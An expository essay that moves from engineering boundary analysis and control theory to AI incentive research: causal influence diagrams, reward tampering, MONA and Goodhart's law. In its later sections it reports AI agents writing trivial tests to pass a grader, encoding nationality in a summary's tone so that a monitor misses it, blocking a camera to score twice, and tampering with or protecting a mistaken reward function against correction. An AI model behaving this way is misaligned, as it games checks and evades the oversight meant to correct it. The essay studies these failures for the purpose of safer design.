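Vincenti's wind-tunnel research shows how hard it can be to find the circumstances that matter. The two triangular wings whose drag reversed the order Puckett predicted were among 19 related wings that Vincenti's group studied at Ames between 1946 and 1948. At 1.53 times the speed of sound, a small disturbance affects only the air inside the Mach cone, which trails behind it. In Puckett's calculation, drag began to fall steeply once the wing's ridge was swept back more sharply than the edge of this cone, and only the forward-ridge wing met that condition.

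Vincenti and his colleagues expected friction to raise the drag of both wings, but not to change which had more. The amount of friction depends on where the smooth layer of air next to the surface turns turbulent, which no one could predict. So the group calculated each wing's total drag twice, once as if the whole layer were smooth and once as if it were all turbulent. The measured drag was about halfway between the two values for the wing with the ridge at mid-chord, and slightly above the fully turbulent value for the wing with the ridge farther forward.

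These calculations pointed to friction but did not prove it. Vincenti then found a British report in the laboratory library, in which W. E. Gray of the Royal Aircraft Establishment described how a drying film of liquid shows where the air is turbulent. Gray's technique was for low speeds, and the Ames group spent about a month adapting it. They sprayed each wing with flat black lacquer, coated it with a glycerin mixture and ran the tunnel for up to 20 minutes. Then they dusted the wing with talcum powder and blew on it. The powder stuck where smooth air had left the surface wet and came off where turbulent air had dried it.

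The extra turbulence that the powder revealed on the forward-ridge wing explains the reversed order, but not how much drag the wing had. With smooth flow over a quarter of its surface, the wing should have had less drag than the fully turbulent estimate, but it had slightly more. The friction estimates were only approximate.

Puckett's theory helped explain why it had failed. Designers of slower aircraft already knew that the boundary layer tends to stay smooth where the pressure falls from front to back and to turn turbulent where it rises. Vincenti's group found that the regions where the theory predicted rising pressure matched the turbulent regions well. But the theory's equations can't be used to calculate how much drag friction adds, so someone had to build the wings and measure the drag.

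The force measurement was enough to show that the theory could mislead a designer, but finding the reason required evidence from the surface of the wing. Vincenti thought the early tests were useful mainly for identifying what further research the theory needed before it could become a good design tool. Kindsvater's tests of the widening pipe were the same kind of assessment, and the simplified theory did well in them.

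### Conditions for a sound boundary analysis

The pipe, the rotor and the wing suggest what a designer needs before relying on conclusions from the boundary alone:

1. **A balance or a bound.** The change in some quantity inside must depend on what crosses the boundary, either exactly or with a limit in one direction.
2. **Measurability at the boundary.** The designer must be able to find out how much of the quantity crosses.
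3. **Validity whatever is inside.** The relation must hold for every interior the device might have.
4. **Indifference to measurement.** Measuring the quantity must not change it.
5. **Combination across parts.** Results for the parts must add up to a result for the whole.
6. **Closure by measurement.** The unknowns that remain must be few enough to measure, or to assume and then check.

Puckett's theory applied only to air without friction, whereas the momentum balance holds whatever the flow inside the control volume, because smooth and turbulent layers both conserve momentum. But a conservation law can be valid without being enough for design. An engineer can find the total drag of an existing wing by drawing a control surface around it and measuring the air in its wake. To predict the drag of a wing that hasn't been built, the engineer must know what the wake will be like, which requires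 a closure assumption or a theory of the flow.

Measurement can go wrong in two ways. An instrument may disturb what it measures, so *The Flow of Dry Water* specifies pressure taps with holes too small to affect the flow. Engineers can usually reduce this error by making the instrument smaller. The device may also behave differently because someone is testing it. Water in a pipe cannot do this, so hydraulic engineers have never had to account for it in their assumptions, but a designer must if the device can detect a test.

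Designers divide their work, so they need results that they can combine. In Vincenti's account, which Pitt quotes, engineers split an aeroplane into major components, then by discipline, then into narrow problems that they attack "in semi-isolation", and they move up and down this hierarchy many times. Balance equations suit this practice well. If two control volumes share a face, whatever leaves one through that face enters the other, so the flows through it cancel when the engineer adds the two balances.

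The measured values that close those balances may not combine as simply. The drag of an assembled aircraft generally differs from the sum of the drags measured on its wing and fuselage separately, because each alters the flow around the other. The momentum balances still add up, but the flow conditions from the separate tests no longer apply.

### Four strengths of statement

Statements about what crosses a boundary come in four kinds, which differ greatly in strength. A tank of water with a sharp-edged hole near the bottom can illustrate all four.

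| Kind of statement | Example for the tank | What it excludes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting identity | Gain in mass = mass in − mass out + mass created | Nothing, by itself | Nowhere, if the list of terms is complete |
| Conservation law | Mass created = 0 | Any gain or loss that the flows do not explain | Nowhere in ordinary engineering |
| Inequality | The jet carries away no more mechanical energy than the water had in the tank | A jet that rises, on average, above the water surface | Nowhere in ordinary engineering, but it sets only a limit |
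| Empirical regularity | The jet narrows to about 62 per cent of the hole's area | Other values, for holes like those tested | Other shapes of opening, such as an inward tube |

An accounting identity is the most certain of these and the least informative. Gray calls the balance principle a statement of logical necessity that needs no conservation law, provided that the analyst writes the terms correctly. It therefore applies to radioactive decay, where a substance disappears inside the region, as well as to water in a pipe. It also applies to quantities that obey no law, such as a company's reputation: the change over a year equals what the company gains from outside, minus what it loses, plus whatever arises within. This equation is true by construction, but nobody could use it to predict next year's reputation.

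The textbook that LibreTexts introduces approaches every physical law through four questions: what the property is, how a system can store it, how it can cross the boundary, and how it can be generated or consumed inside. Answers to the first three give an accounting identity. Predictive power comes from the fourth, which the laws of physics answer for every property in the book. Anyone who proposes a balance in a new field should be able to answer the fourth question independently of the data the balance is meant to explain. Otherwise, any mismatch with the data can be explained away by adjusting the generation term.

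An inequality can settle a design question. Suppose the hole in the tank has an area of 1 cm² and lies 1.25 m below the surface, and a pipe supplies 0.5 kg of water per second. The energy limit on the jet's speed is √(2 × 9.81 × 1.25) = 4.95 m/s, so at most 0.495 kg can leave each second. The engineer therefore knows that the tank cannot run dry, without knowing how the jet contracts. The empirical value of 62 per cent gives a better estimate, an outflow of 0.31 kg/s and a gain of 0.19 kg/s, but only for a hole of the tested kind. If a bad casting rounded the hole's edges, the estimate would be wrong, but the limit would still hold.

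### Black boxes and the dissipation inequality

A design tool may not need a conserved substance if a limit is enough. Researchers in control theory, the mathematics of steering and stabilising systems, developed such tools during the last century. These tools apply to computer programs as well as machines.

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, treated the black box as a general problem. *The Black Box*, reading notes on the book, describes his opening example of a defective, sealed bomb-sight. An engineer may apply any voltages or shocks to its input terminals and record the output, but may not open it. Ashby wanted a theory of how machines behave, whatever they are made of. According to *W. Ross Ashby's An Introduction to Cybernetics Notes*, even the laws of physics were irrelevant to this theory, since one can invent arbitrary laws and work out how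 a system that followed them would behave.

An engineer with a sealed pump knows before any test that, in steady flow, as much water will leave it as enters. Ashby's boxes are too general for any such rule to hold for all of them, so the engineer has only a record of past inputs and outputs, which by itself places no limit on the next output. The same input can even produce different outputs at different times if the box retains something from earlier inputs. To reason about such a box, the engineer needs an additional assumption about its possible behaviour.

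In 1972 the control theorist Jan Willems published a kind of assumption that does much of the work of an energy balance. The engineer first chooses a supply rate s, which is any function of the input u and the output y. The system is dissipative if there is also a function V of its internal state x, called the storage function, such that between any two times t₁ and t₂

V(x(t₂)) ≤ V(x(t₁)) + ∫ s(u(t), y(t)) dt

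where the integral runs from t₁ to t₂. The lecture slides *Dissipative Systems* state the condition in this form. In words, what the system stores can grow no faster than what comes in through the boundary. Van der Schaft (2017), in *Dissipative Systems Theory*, adds that storage is never negative and that the inequality must hold for every starting state and every allowed input.

When someone pushes a cart along a rough floor, the input is the force, the output is the speed, and the supply rate is their product, the power. The storage is the cart's kinetic energy, which grows by the work done on the cart minus the heat lost to friction. Leaving the heat out of this energy balance gives the dissipation inequality, in which the storage never grows by more than the work.

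But the supply need not be energy. Take a program that reads a stream of numbers and outputs the average of the latest number and the one before. Nothing in it is conserved. Let the supply at each step be u² − y², the square of the input minus the square of the output, and let the storage be ½p², where p is the number the program remembers from the step before. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so y² ≤ ½u² + ½p². Rearranging this gives

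½u² − ½p² ≤ u² − y²

The left side is the increase in storage, because u becomes the remembered number, and the right side is the supply. If the program starts with p = 0 and receives a 4, it outputs 2. The supply is 16 − 4 = 12 and the storage rises by 8. If a 0 follows, the program outputs 2 again, the supply is −4 and the storage falls by 8. At both steps the change in storage is less than the supply. Over any run that starts from p = 0, the sum of the squared outputs never exceeds the sum of the squared inputs.

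Dissipation inequalities also combine. When two dissipative systems are connected so that each takes in whatever supply the other gives out, the shared supply cancels and the sum of the two storages is a storage for the pair. The same cancellation removes the shared face of two control volumes. If no supply enters, the storage cannot increase. Willems (2007), in *Dissipative Dynamical Systems*, connects this with Aleksandr Lyapunov's older theory, in which engineers show that a system is stable by finding a quantity that never grows as the system runs.

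Conservation of momentum holds for every pump, even one that nobody has inspected, but an engineer has to find a storage function for each particular system. In the averaging program, that took knowledge of what the program remembers. Willems describes constructing storage functions as a very extensively studied problem, especially for linear systems, whose response to two inputs together is the sum of their responses to each. Once an engineer has found a storage function, other people can use the inequality and ignore the interior, but someone must first examine the interior or prove something about it.

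### Gains around a loop

The small-gain theorem, which George Zames published in 1966, shows how much designers can get from such an inequality. It concerns feedback loops, in which two systems each take the other's output as input. These loops often cause trouble because a small disturbance can grow each time it goes round, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and the loudspeaker starts to howl.

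The size of a signal is the square root of the sum of its squared values over a stretch of time. A system has a gain of at most γ if, starting from rest, its output is never larger than γ times its input. This bound follows from a dissipation inequality with the supply rate γ²u² − y², so the averaging program has a gain of at most 1. The theorem is that a loop of two systems stays bounded if the product of their gains is less than 1.

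Suppose system A has a gain of 0.5 and system B a gain of 1.5, and a disturbance of size 1 enters at A's input, where B's output also arrives. Call the size of everything that enters A e. A's output is at most 0.5e, and B turns this into at most 1.5 × 0.5e = 0.75e. The input to A consists of the disturbance and B's output, so

e ≤ 1 + 0.75e

and therefore e ≤ 4. A's output can never exceed 2, and B's can never exceed 3. One can also follow the disturbance round the loop. It returns with a size of at most 0.75, then 0.5625, and so on, and the sum of the whole series is 4. The loop is safe even though B on its own amplifies its input. The engineer who connects the two systems needs to know two numbers and nothing about how either of them works.

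If A's gain were 0.8, the product would be 1.2 and the theorem would not apply, but the loop might still be safe. Suppose each system multiplies its input by its gain, and B's output returns immediately with its sign reversed, so that it opposes the disturbance. Then e = 1 − 1.2e, so the disturbance shrinks to about 0.45. If the same signal returns one step late, a single pulse comes back with a size of 1.2, then 1.44, and keeps growing. Gains don't include sign or timing, so they can't distinguish these two loops. Control engineers who rely on gains alone therefore have to reject some designs that would have worked.

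A gain is harder to obtain than a pressure or a flow rate, because it is a limit over all possible inputs and a test covers only the inputs that the engineer tries. If the largest ratio of output to input in ten thousand tests of system A is 0.5, its gain is at least 0.5. An untried input might produce a ratio of 0.8, and the guarantee would then no longer hold for the loop. To establish that the gain is at most 0.5, the engineer has to prove it from the system's equations or assume that the untried inputs resemble the tried ones in the respects that matter.

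## Causal influence diagrams: reading incentives from the structure of a task

Finding a storage function or a gain is seldom practical for a large neural network. A causal influence diagram instead starts from the task, so it requires no knowledge of the network's weights. The designer draws which variables affect which, marks what the AI system decides and what it is rewarded for, and uses the diagram to identify which parts of the world the system could gain by influencing. The firmest results rule out such incentives. If the diagram lacks a certain kind of path, the system gains no reward by influencing a variable, whatever the quantities in the task are.

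### Three kinds of node

Decision analysts have long used influence diagrams to help people choose well. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them to predict the behaviour of systems that learn to maximise an objective. Each diagram is a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. A decision node is a choice made by the agent, the system under study. A utility node is a number that counts towards the agent's score. All other variables are structure nodes, called chance nodes in some papers. An arrow into a structure or utility node stands for a direct causal effect. An arrow into a decision node means the agent observes that variable before choosing. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected total utility.

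The graph contains no numbers. To calculate a utility, the analyst must give each node a function that calculates its value from the nodes that point to it and some random noise. Many sets of functions fit the same graph, and the graph "admits" an incentive if at least one set produces it. An arrow means that one node may affect another, not that it does, because a function can ignore an input. A diagram can therefore establish that an incentive is absent but never that it is present, as Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) explain in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*.

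### When one variable carries information about another

Some incentives concern information, so the analyst has to know whether the agent could learn anything about one variable by observing another. D-separation is the test for this. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with a system that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The best intake depends on how active the user is, which the system can't observe. It observes a step count from a fitness tracker and a rough estimate of walking distance that a program computes from the step count alone.

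The step count is useful because activity affects both the steps and the user's fitness:

step count ← activity → fitness

The distance estimate connects to fitness only by way of the step count:

distance estimate ← step count ← activity → fitness

Since the system already knows the step count, the estimate adds nothing.

Information can pass along a chain A → B → C or a fork A ← B → C unless B is already known. In a collider, A → B ← C, information can pass only if B or something that B affects is known. For example, a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm. Learning of an earthquake normally doesn't change the probability of a burglary, but once the alarm has rung, it lowers that probability. Two variables are d-separated, given what is known, if every path between them is blocked somewhere. Neither then carries any information about the other, whatever functions the analyst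 puts into the graph.

### Four questions to ask of a variable

An observation is requisite if at least one utility that the decision can affect is not d-separated from it, given the decision and the other observations. In the fitness example, the step count is requisite and the distance estimate is not. Deleting the arrows from non-requisite observations to the decision gives the minimal reduction of the graph, and there is always an optimal policy that does not use the observations whose arrows were deleted. Everitt, Carey and colleagues define four notions and prove an exact graphical test for each. A directed path follows the arrows forwards.

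| Notion | Question about a variable X | Test on the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Would the agent do better if it observed X before deciding? | X is not downstream of the decision, and would be a requisite observation if an arrow ran from X to the decision |
| Response incentive | Does every optimal policy respond to some change in X? | The minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the decision |
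| Value of control | Would the agent do better if it could set X itself? | The minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility |
| Instrumental control incentive | Does the decision affect the agent's utility by way of X? | The graph has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility |

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the answers differ. A lecturer decides whether to put a lecture online and wants students to do well in a test. Attendance has an instrumental control incentive because the decision affects attendance, which affects the test results. Student illness also affects attendance. The lecturer would gain from preventing illness or knowing about it in advance, so illness has value of control and value of information. But the lecturer can do neither, so illness has no instrumental control incentive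 and no response incentive. The number of graduate students in the class does have a response incentive, because the lecturer can take it into account and has reason to.

Value of control alone would overstate what an agent is likely to attempt. As Carey and colleagues point out, a chess program would always benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to cause it.

### Why no path means no incentive

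The test for an instrumental control incentive has the shortest proof, and designers rely on it most. Let U be the agent's total utility, d an alternative decision, and X_d the value a variable X would take if the agent chose d. Then U(X_d) is the utility the agent would get if X alone took that value and everything else followed from the agent's actual decision. In a given situation, X has an instrumental control incentive if under every optimal policy there is some d for which the expected values of U(X_d) and U differ.

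Suppose that no directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility. Then at least one half of the path is missing:

1. If no path runs from the decision to X, the decision cannot change X. So X_d = X, and U(X_d) = U.
2. If no path runs from X to any utility, changing X changes no utility. So again U(X_d) = U.

The two utilities are equal in every case, so there is no incentive. Everitt, Carey and colleagues also prove the converse, that for any graph with such a path, some choice of functions creates the incentive. No test that uses only the graph can therefore correctly rule out the incentive in more graphs.

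The proof holds for any functions and any policy, optimal or not, much as the momentum balance holds for both smooth and turbulent flow. Optimality matters only when we infer from "influencing X does not benefit the agent" that "the agent will not set out to influence X". That inference is a closure assumption about the system that training produces.

An optimal agent may still change X as a side effect. *Agent Incentives* allows for a variable that has no effect on utility but that every optimal policy affects in the same way. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally defines intention and proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a directed path runs from its decision through that outcome to a utility. The path test can therefore rule out intended changes to X, but not accidental ones.

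### The grade predictor

In the first of the two main examples in *Agent Incentives*, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades, and the model's utility is its accuracy. The model observes each applicant's gender and high school. By assumption, race affects which school an applicant attends, the school affects the quality of their education, education affects their grade, and gender affects none of these.

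Gender is d-separated from accuracy, so the minimal reduction removes its arrow to the prediction but keeps the school's. This leaves a directed path from race through the school to the prediction, so the graph admits a response incentive on race. Where that incentive exists, every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair, meaning that changing an applicant's race, and the schooling it affects, would change the prediction for at least some applicants. A policy could also be unfair with respect to gender, but this would not make it more accurate.

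The redesign removes the applicant's high school from the model's inputs. No path then leads from race to the prediction, so the response incentive disappears. But race now has value of information, which it lacked before because the school already provided everything race could reveal about the grade. If race later reached the model through another input, such as a home address, an optimal policy would use it.

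The redesign also makes the model less accurate. In the example as drawn, the only remaining input is gender, which predicts nothing, so the best the model can do is give every applicant the same grade. A real university would add other inputs and would have to decide whether race affects each one. The diagram shows which routes to examine, but it doesn't show how much accuracy to give up to close one.

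### The recommender paid for predicted clicks

The other example is a system that chooses a series of posts for a user and earns utility from clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by influencing the user's opinions. A directed path therefore runs from the decision through the user's opinions to the utility.

Suppose that the system can show a balanced series of 100 posts or a polarising one, with these results:

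| | Balanced series | Polarising series |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks if the user's opinions stayed as they were | 30 | 20 |
| Clicks with the opinions that the series produces | 30 | 50 |

An optimal system shows the polarising series and gets 50 clicks. If the user saw those posts but kept the opinions that the balanced series would have left, the system would get only 20. The system gains the 30-click difference between U and U(X_d) by changing the user's opinions.

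Everitt, Carey and colleagues propose rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead, using a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The polarising series now scores 20 and the balanced one 30, so an optimal system shows the balanced series. The posts may still change the user's opinions, but no arrow leads from the changed opinions to the utility. The system still has an instrumental control incentive on predicted clicks, so it has reason to choose posts that the user would like.

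The result depends on the prediction model's numbers. If its developers trained it on people who had already seen a long run of polarising posts, it might predict 45 clicks for the polarising series, and an optimal system would show that series after all. The diagram would be the same, because this user's changed opinions still do not increase the system's reward, but the user would end up polarised as a side effect. Everitt, Carey and colleagues warn against such a model and suggest training the model instead on how many clicks each post gets when users see that post on its own.

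### Tampering with the reward

A reward function is a program on a computer, and an agent with access to that computer may be able to change it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues study this in a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The agent can correct this by visiting the user's square. It can also step on two other squares, one that flips the reward for a rock between −1 and +1 and one that does the same for a diamond.

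The path from the agent's action to the next reward function, and from there to the next reward, can give the agent an incentive to tamper with the function. In this grid, an optimal agent does tamper. It sets both reward values to +1 and collects everything. One remedy, which goes back to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is to have the agent score all its plans by its current reward function. The agent would then seem to gain nothing by changing the function.

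The diagram shows a path missing from this argument. If the agent's plans account for its later actions following whatever reward function is then in place, a path runs from its current action to the next reward function, to its next action, and then to outcomes the agent scores with its current reward function. An optimal agent of this type avoids the user to protect its mistaken reward function, and gathers rocks. If the agent instead plans as though its current reward function would govern all its later actions, the path disappears. It then lets the user correct the reward function and gathers diamonds.

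This conclusion needs two further assumptions, each represented by a missing arrow in the diagram. The reward function must not affect the world directly, and the reward for a state must depend only on that state. The first would fail if other parties could read the agent's reward function, because the agent might gain by changing that function to convince them it would cooperate. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues remark that such assumptions are easy to miss without careful causal modelling. Drawing the diagram helps expose them, much as drawing the control surface makes an engineer account for the pressure on every part of it.

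### Removing a path from the objective

A designer often can't remove a causal effect from the world but can remove it from the agent's objective. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) does this for "delicate" variables, such as a person's political beliefs, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. The method scores each action only by its effect on reward along the permitted causal paths, with the delicate variable set to the value it would have had under some default behaviour.

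In the simplest test of the path-specific objective, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary optimal agent pushes the person in and earns 10. With the path-specific objective, the agent scores every plan as if the person were still on the path, so the short way is worth nothing and the agent goes the long way. If a random slip by the agent puts the person in the river anyway, the agent then takes the short way, so it still responds to the person's position without deliberately moving the person to earn more.

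A second test used a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users grow more interested in whatever they see, and the designers treated users' preferences as delicate. Over 100 runs, the path-specific objective slowed the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy, but it didn't stop the drift, and even random recommendations caused some. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt conclude that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate variable is "stable", meaning that behaviour not aimed at it rarely does harm. They know of no general way to prove stability.

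Beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't determine the effects along chosen paths, so the designer needs a simulator or extra assumptions to estimate what value the delicate variable would have taken by default.

### MONA: training one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies the path test to reinforcement learning over many steps. It addresses plans in which an early action sets up an undeserved later reward and human overseers may not notice. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with all the rewards that follow it. Its diagram therefore has paths from an action through every later state to later rewards, and admits an instrumental control incentive on each of those states.

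MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", credits an action only with the reward for its own step. To keep the agent from being short-sighted, an overseer adds an approval score for how useful the action looks for the future. Later states and rewards then have no path to the utility of the present action, so by the theorem the agent has no instrumental control incentive over them. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present action.

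The researchers compared the two methods on three tasks and gave both the same rewards in each. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write trivial tests. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Over the whole task, MONA agents earned less reward in training than ordinary agents but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

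In the second task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. The researchers rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA agents scored about that. Ordinary agents scored higher because they had learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. A monitor that penalised any mention of nationality found almost nothing. When the researchers switched the nationality on otherwise identical applications, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply and the MONA agents' did not.

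The third task was a four-by-four grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but an agent that blocks the camera with one box can score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from the original team's released data. After ordinary training with a neural network, the agent exploited the camera in 91.5 per cent of episodes and acted as intended in 7.7 per cent. With MONA, the figures were 0.0 and 99.9 per cent.

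These results agree with the diagram, but they depend on the designer keeping out any arrow from what actually happens next to approval. Approval must come from the overseer's forecast. In the loan task, the researchers instead based approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from each summary. The agent learned to pass nationality to the copy, and the exploit returned.

Approval in the grid came from a perfect solution of the task, which real overseers would not have. Heath replaced it with approval that a program learned from examples. The best run showed no exploitation, but only 11.9 per cent of its episodes went as intended. The most likely explanation is that the agent had learned little of anything, since Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. The runs don't show whether learned approval would stay safe in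 an agent that had mastered the task.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems. It can rule out good plans that the overseer does not understand, and it does not prevent exploits that fit within one step, such as code that merely recognises the tests.

### Diagrams drawn by language models, and diagrams joined together

In the more recent *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), Hahm, Jin and colleagues use the diagram differently. They have a language model draw a diagram of its own task, reason from it before acting, and revise it as it learns more. They tested models from 2024 on 4,050 cases of risky code. With this method, GPT-4o refused 46.9 per cent of cases, compared with 30.8 per cent under the benchmark's own safety prompt and 17.8 per cent under a plain prompt. The method also led two of the models to complete up to 14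 per cent fewer harmless phone tasks, mainly because they stopped to ask the user's permission before reading messages.

The diagram here is a reasoning aid, used without the theorems. A program checks it for loops and disconnected pieces, but nothing checks that its arrows match the world. The increase in refusals is useful, but it is evidence about prompting rather than incentives.

Designers also need to combine analyses of separate parts. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends these models so that one can have open inputs that another supplies. Its first example is a consumer who lives for two periods. Savings are the only link between the periods, so the analyst can work out the best use of any given savings in the second period, and then choose how much to spend in the first. Savings act like the shared face of two control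 volumes, except that the first period's calculation also depends on how much each level of savings will be worth later.

Decision problems can combine in this way, but the combined problem may contain an incentive that neither part has alone. For example, suppose the recommender is rewarded for predicted clicks, and another team retrains the prediction model every week on users' latest clicks. The first team's diagram has no path from opinions to utility, and the second team's has no path from a decision to opinions. The joint diagram has a path from this week's posts through opinions and clicks to next week's prediction model, and on to next week's utility. If the system's training counts next week's utility, the incentive that the redesign removed returns. Unlike momentum balances, correct findings of "no incentive" for the parts may not add up to a correct finding for the whole, so someone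 has to draw the joint diagram and test it again.

### Whether the diagram is right, and whether strength matters

Everitt, Carey and colleagues acknowledge that the causal relationships must be known, and add that many of them follow from the designer's own choices. In MONA, for example, later rewards have no path to the utility of the present action because the training program leaves them out, and anyone can confirm this by reading the code. Other arrows depend on facts about the world, such as whether posts change a user's opinions or whether race affects an applicant's address. If a designer wrongly omits one of these, the theorem is still valid but the guarantee drawn from it is false. The same thing happens when an engineer leaves a force off the control surface.

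*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives a procedure for automatically placing the value nodes of an influence diagram. This helps to represent what the designer values, but the procedure takes the causal graph of the other variables as input, and the designer must still work out that graph, which is the harder part. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses causal influence diagrams to formalise the problem of getting a system to report what it knows. This extends the use of the notation but does not make it easier to establish the causal links in a diagram.

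The path test does not require the designer to know how strong each influence is, which is an advantage when it finds no path. When it does find one, it does not show how strong the influence along it is. The graph would be the same if the polarising series gained the recommender a tenth of a click by way of opinions instead of 30 clicks. In a realistic task, most things that an agent can affect have some route to its reward, so a designer who rejected every design with a path to something delicate would have little left to build. Control engineers, by contrast, can reduce a gain until the loop passes, because a gain is a number. To compare two designs that both contain a path, the designer must estimate the functions relating the variables, and the analysis then depends on the details.

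### Whether a trained system pursues its reward

The remaining premise is that the trained policy is optimal or nearly optimal for the stated utility. Carey and colleagues claim only that incentives predict behaviour "imperfectly", for an agent smart enough to do what helps it attain its goals. Alexander Turner challenged the premise more directly in a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. Turner argues that reinforcement learning strengthens the computations that led to a reward. It can strengthen only what the system did in training, and it need not produce a system that aims at reward. An agent that earned its reward by pushing boxes into a hole may simply have acquired a tendency to push boxes into holes. If it never blocked the camera during training, it may have no tendency to do so, even if blocking the camera would increase its reward.

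Two incidents from the MONA research support Turner, because in both the trained policy did not exploit a path to higher reward as an optimal policy would. In the loan task, the researchers once accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. An optimal policy would have stated nationality openly, collecting that reward while also making perfect decisions. The ordinary agent kept hiding it in the tone of the summary. The researchers think the model's existing disposition not to mention nationality shaped what it tried. They also built an auction game in which two agents could earn more by agreeing in advance who would win each sale. The agents tried this and received the higher rewards but then returned to ordinary bidding, which the researchers attribute to their training set-up.

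One reply is that motives matter less as training improves. If tampering increases reward in some situation, a policy that earns nearly all the reward available there must be tampering, whatever its aims. Ordinary training found the exploit in all three main MONA tasks. But this argument applies only to situations that training includes and explores well. Experiments are needed to determine how often training produces a system that seeks reward in general.

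A better reply is to read the diagram as a description of the training signal. On this reading, training can reinforce actions for their effects on a variable if and only if there is a path through that variable. This assumes nothing about what the system wants, so Turner's objection doesn't apply. It also fits a camera-task experiment that started from a policy that always exploited the camera. MONA trained the exploit away in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch.

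Farquhar, Varma and colleagues state that MONA removes the incentive that reinforcement learning supplies but does not guarantee that the policy will avoid exploits. A model may already be disposed to use them because of earlier training, and they cite Richard Ngo's argument that a system trained myopically may still learn to plan ahead. The policy in the camera experiment misbehaved during training, when the reward could correct it. A policy that blocked cameras only after training would not have been corrected.

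## Goodhart taxonomies and the measured cost of optimising a proxy

An influence diagram can show that a system gains reward by a route its designer did not want, but not how much the designer loses as a result. That loss depends on how far the proxy diverges from the goal under optimisation. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, writing that a "statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for the purpose of control. Most people know Goodhart's law in the version that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

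Neither wording helps a designer much, because every system that learns from a reward uses a measure as its target, and many such systems work well. A designer needs to know how a particular proxy will fail and how hard they can optimise it before it does.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) models a "regulator" that cares about a goal G but can observe only a metric M, and accepts only states of the world that score above some threshold on M. The paper distinguishes four mechanisms by which this can go wrong, which it calls regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

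Regressional failure needs nothing more than noise. The metric equals the goal plus an independent error X:

M = G + X

A candidate with a very high score probably has both a high true value and a lucky error. Suppose that G and X each average zero and follow the same bell curve, or normal distribution, and that someone picks a candidate with a score of 4. Nothing distinguishes the two contributions, so on average each supplies half of the score, and the expected true value is 2. If the spreads differ, the rule for normal distributions is

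expected G = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X))

where Var, the variance, is the average squared distance from the mean. With an error variance three times that of the goal, a score of 4 would mean an expected true value of only 1. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact metric escapes this effect. It is also the easiest to live with. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, suggests that one should "just use Bayes", which here means marking the score down by the formula. The highest score is still the best bet, because the expected true value rises with the score.

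Extremal failure happens when optimisation leads to cases unlike those in which people observed the link between metric and goal. Suppose that the true value of choosing a number x is x − 0.01x², and that a designer who has only seen values of x up to 10 adopts x itself as the metric. Within that range the metric is never wrong by more than 1. If an optimiser pushes x to 100, the metric reads 100 and the true value is 0, whereas x = 50 would have been worth 25. Here the designer's rule was too simple. In other cases the rule is right for the observed range, but a different one applies beyond some point a:

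G = M + b when M ≤ a, and G = M + c when M > a

Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads low in winds stronger than it was built for. The remedy is to stay close to familiar cases, or to collect data from the unfamiliar ones before optimising further.

Causal failure arises when someone acts on the world instead of choosing among candidates that already exist. A metric may track a goal because the two share a cause, or because the goal affects the metric through an intermediate variable. Changing the metric directly then does nothing for the goal, as when a teacher alters the grades in the register. An action can even break a link that the person taking it understood correctly. For example, someone who uses measured wind speeds to site windmills may build so many that they slow the wind. Manheim and Garrabrant describe these cases more with causal diagrams than with formulas.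 The remedy is to work out the causal structure before acting. One way to apply it is to redesign a task to remove an incentive, as in the case of the recommender that was rewarded for predicted clicks.

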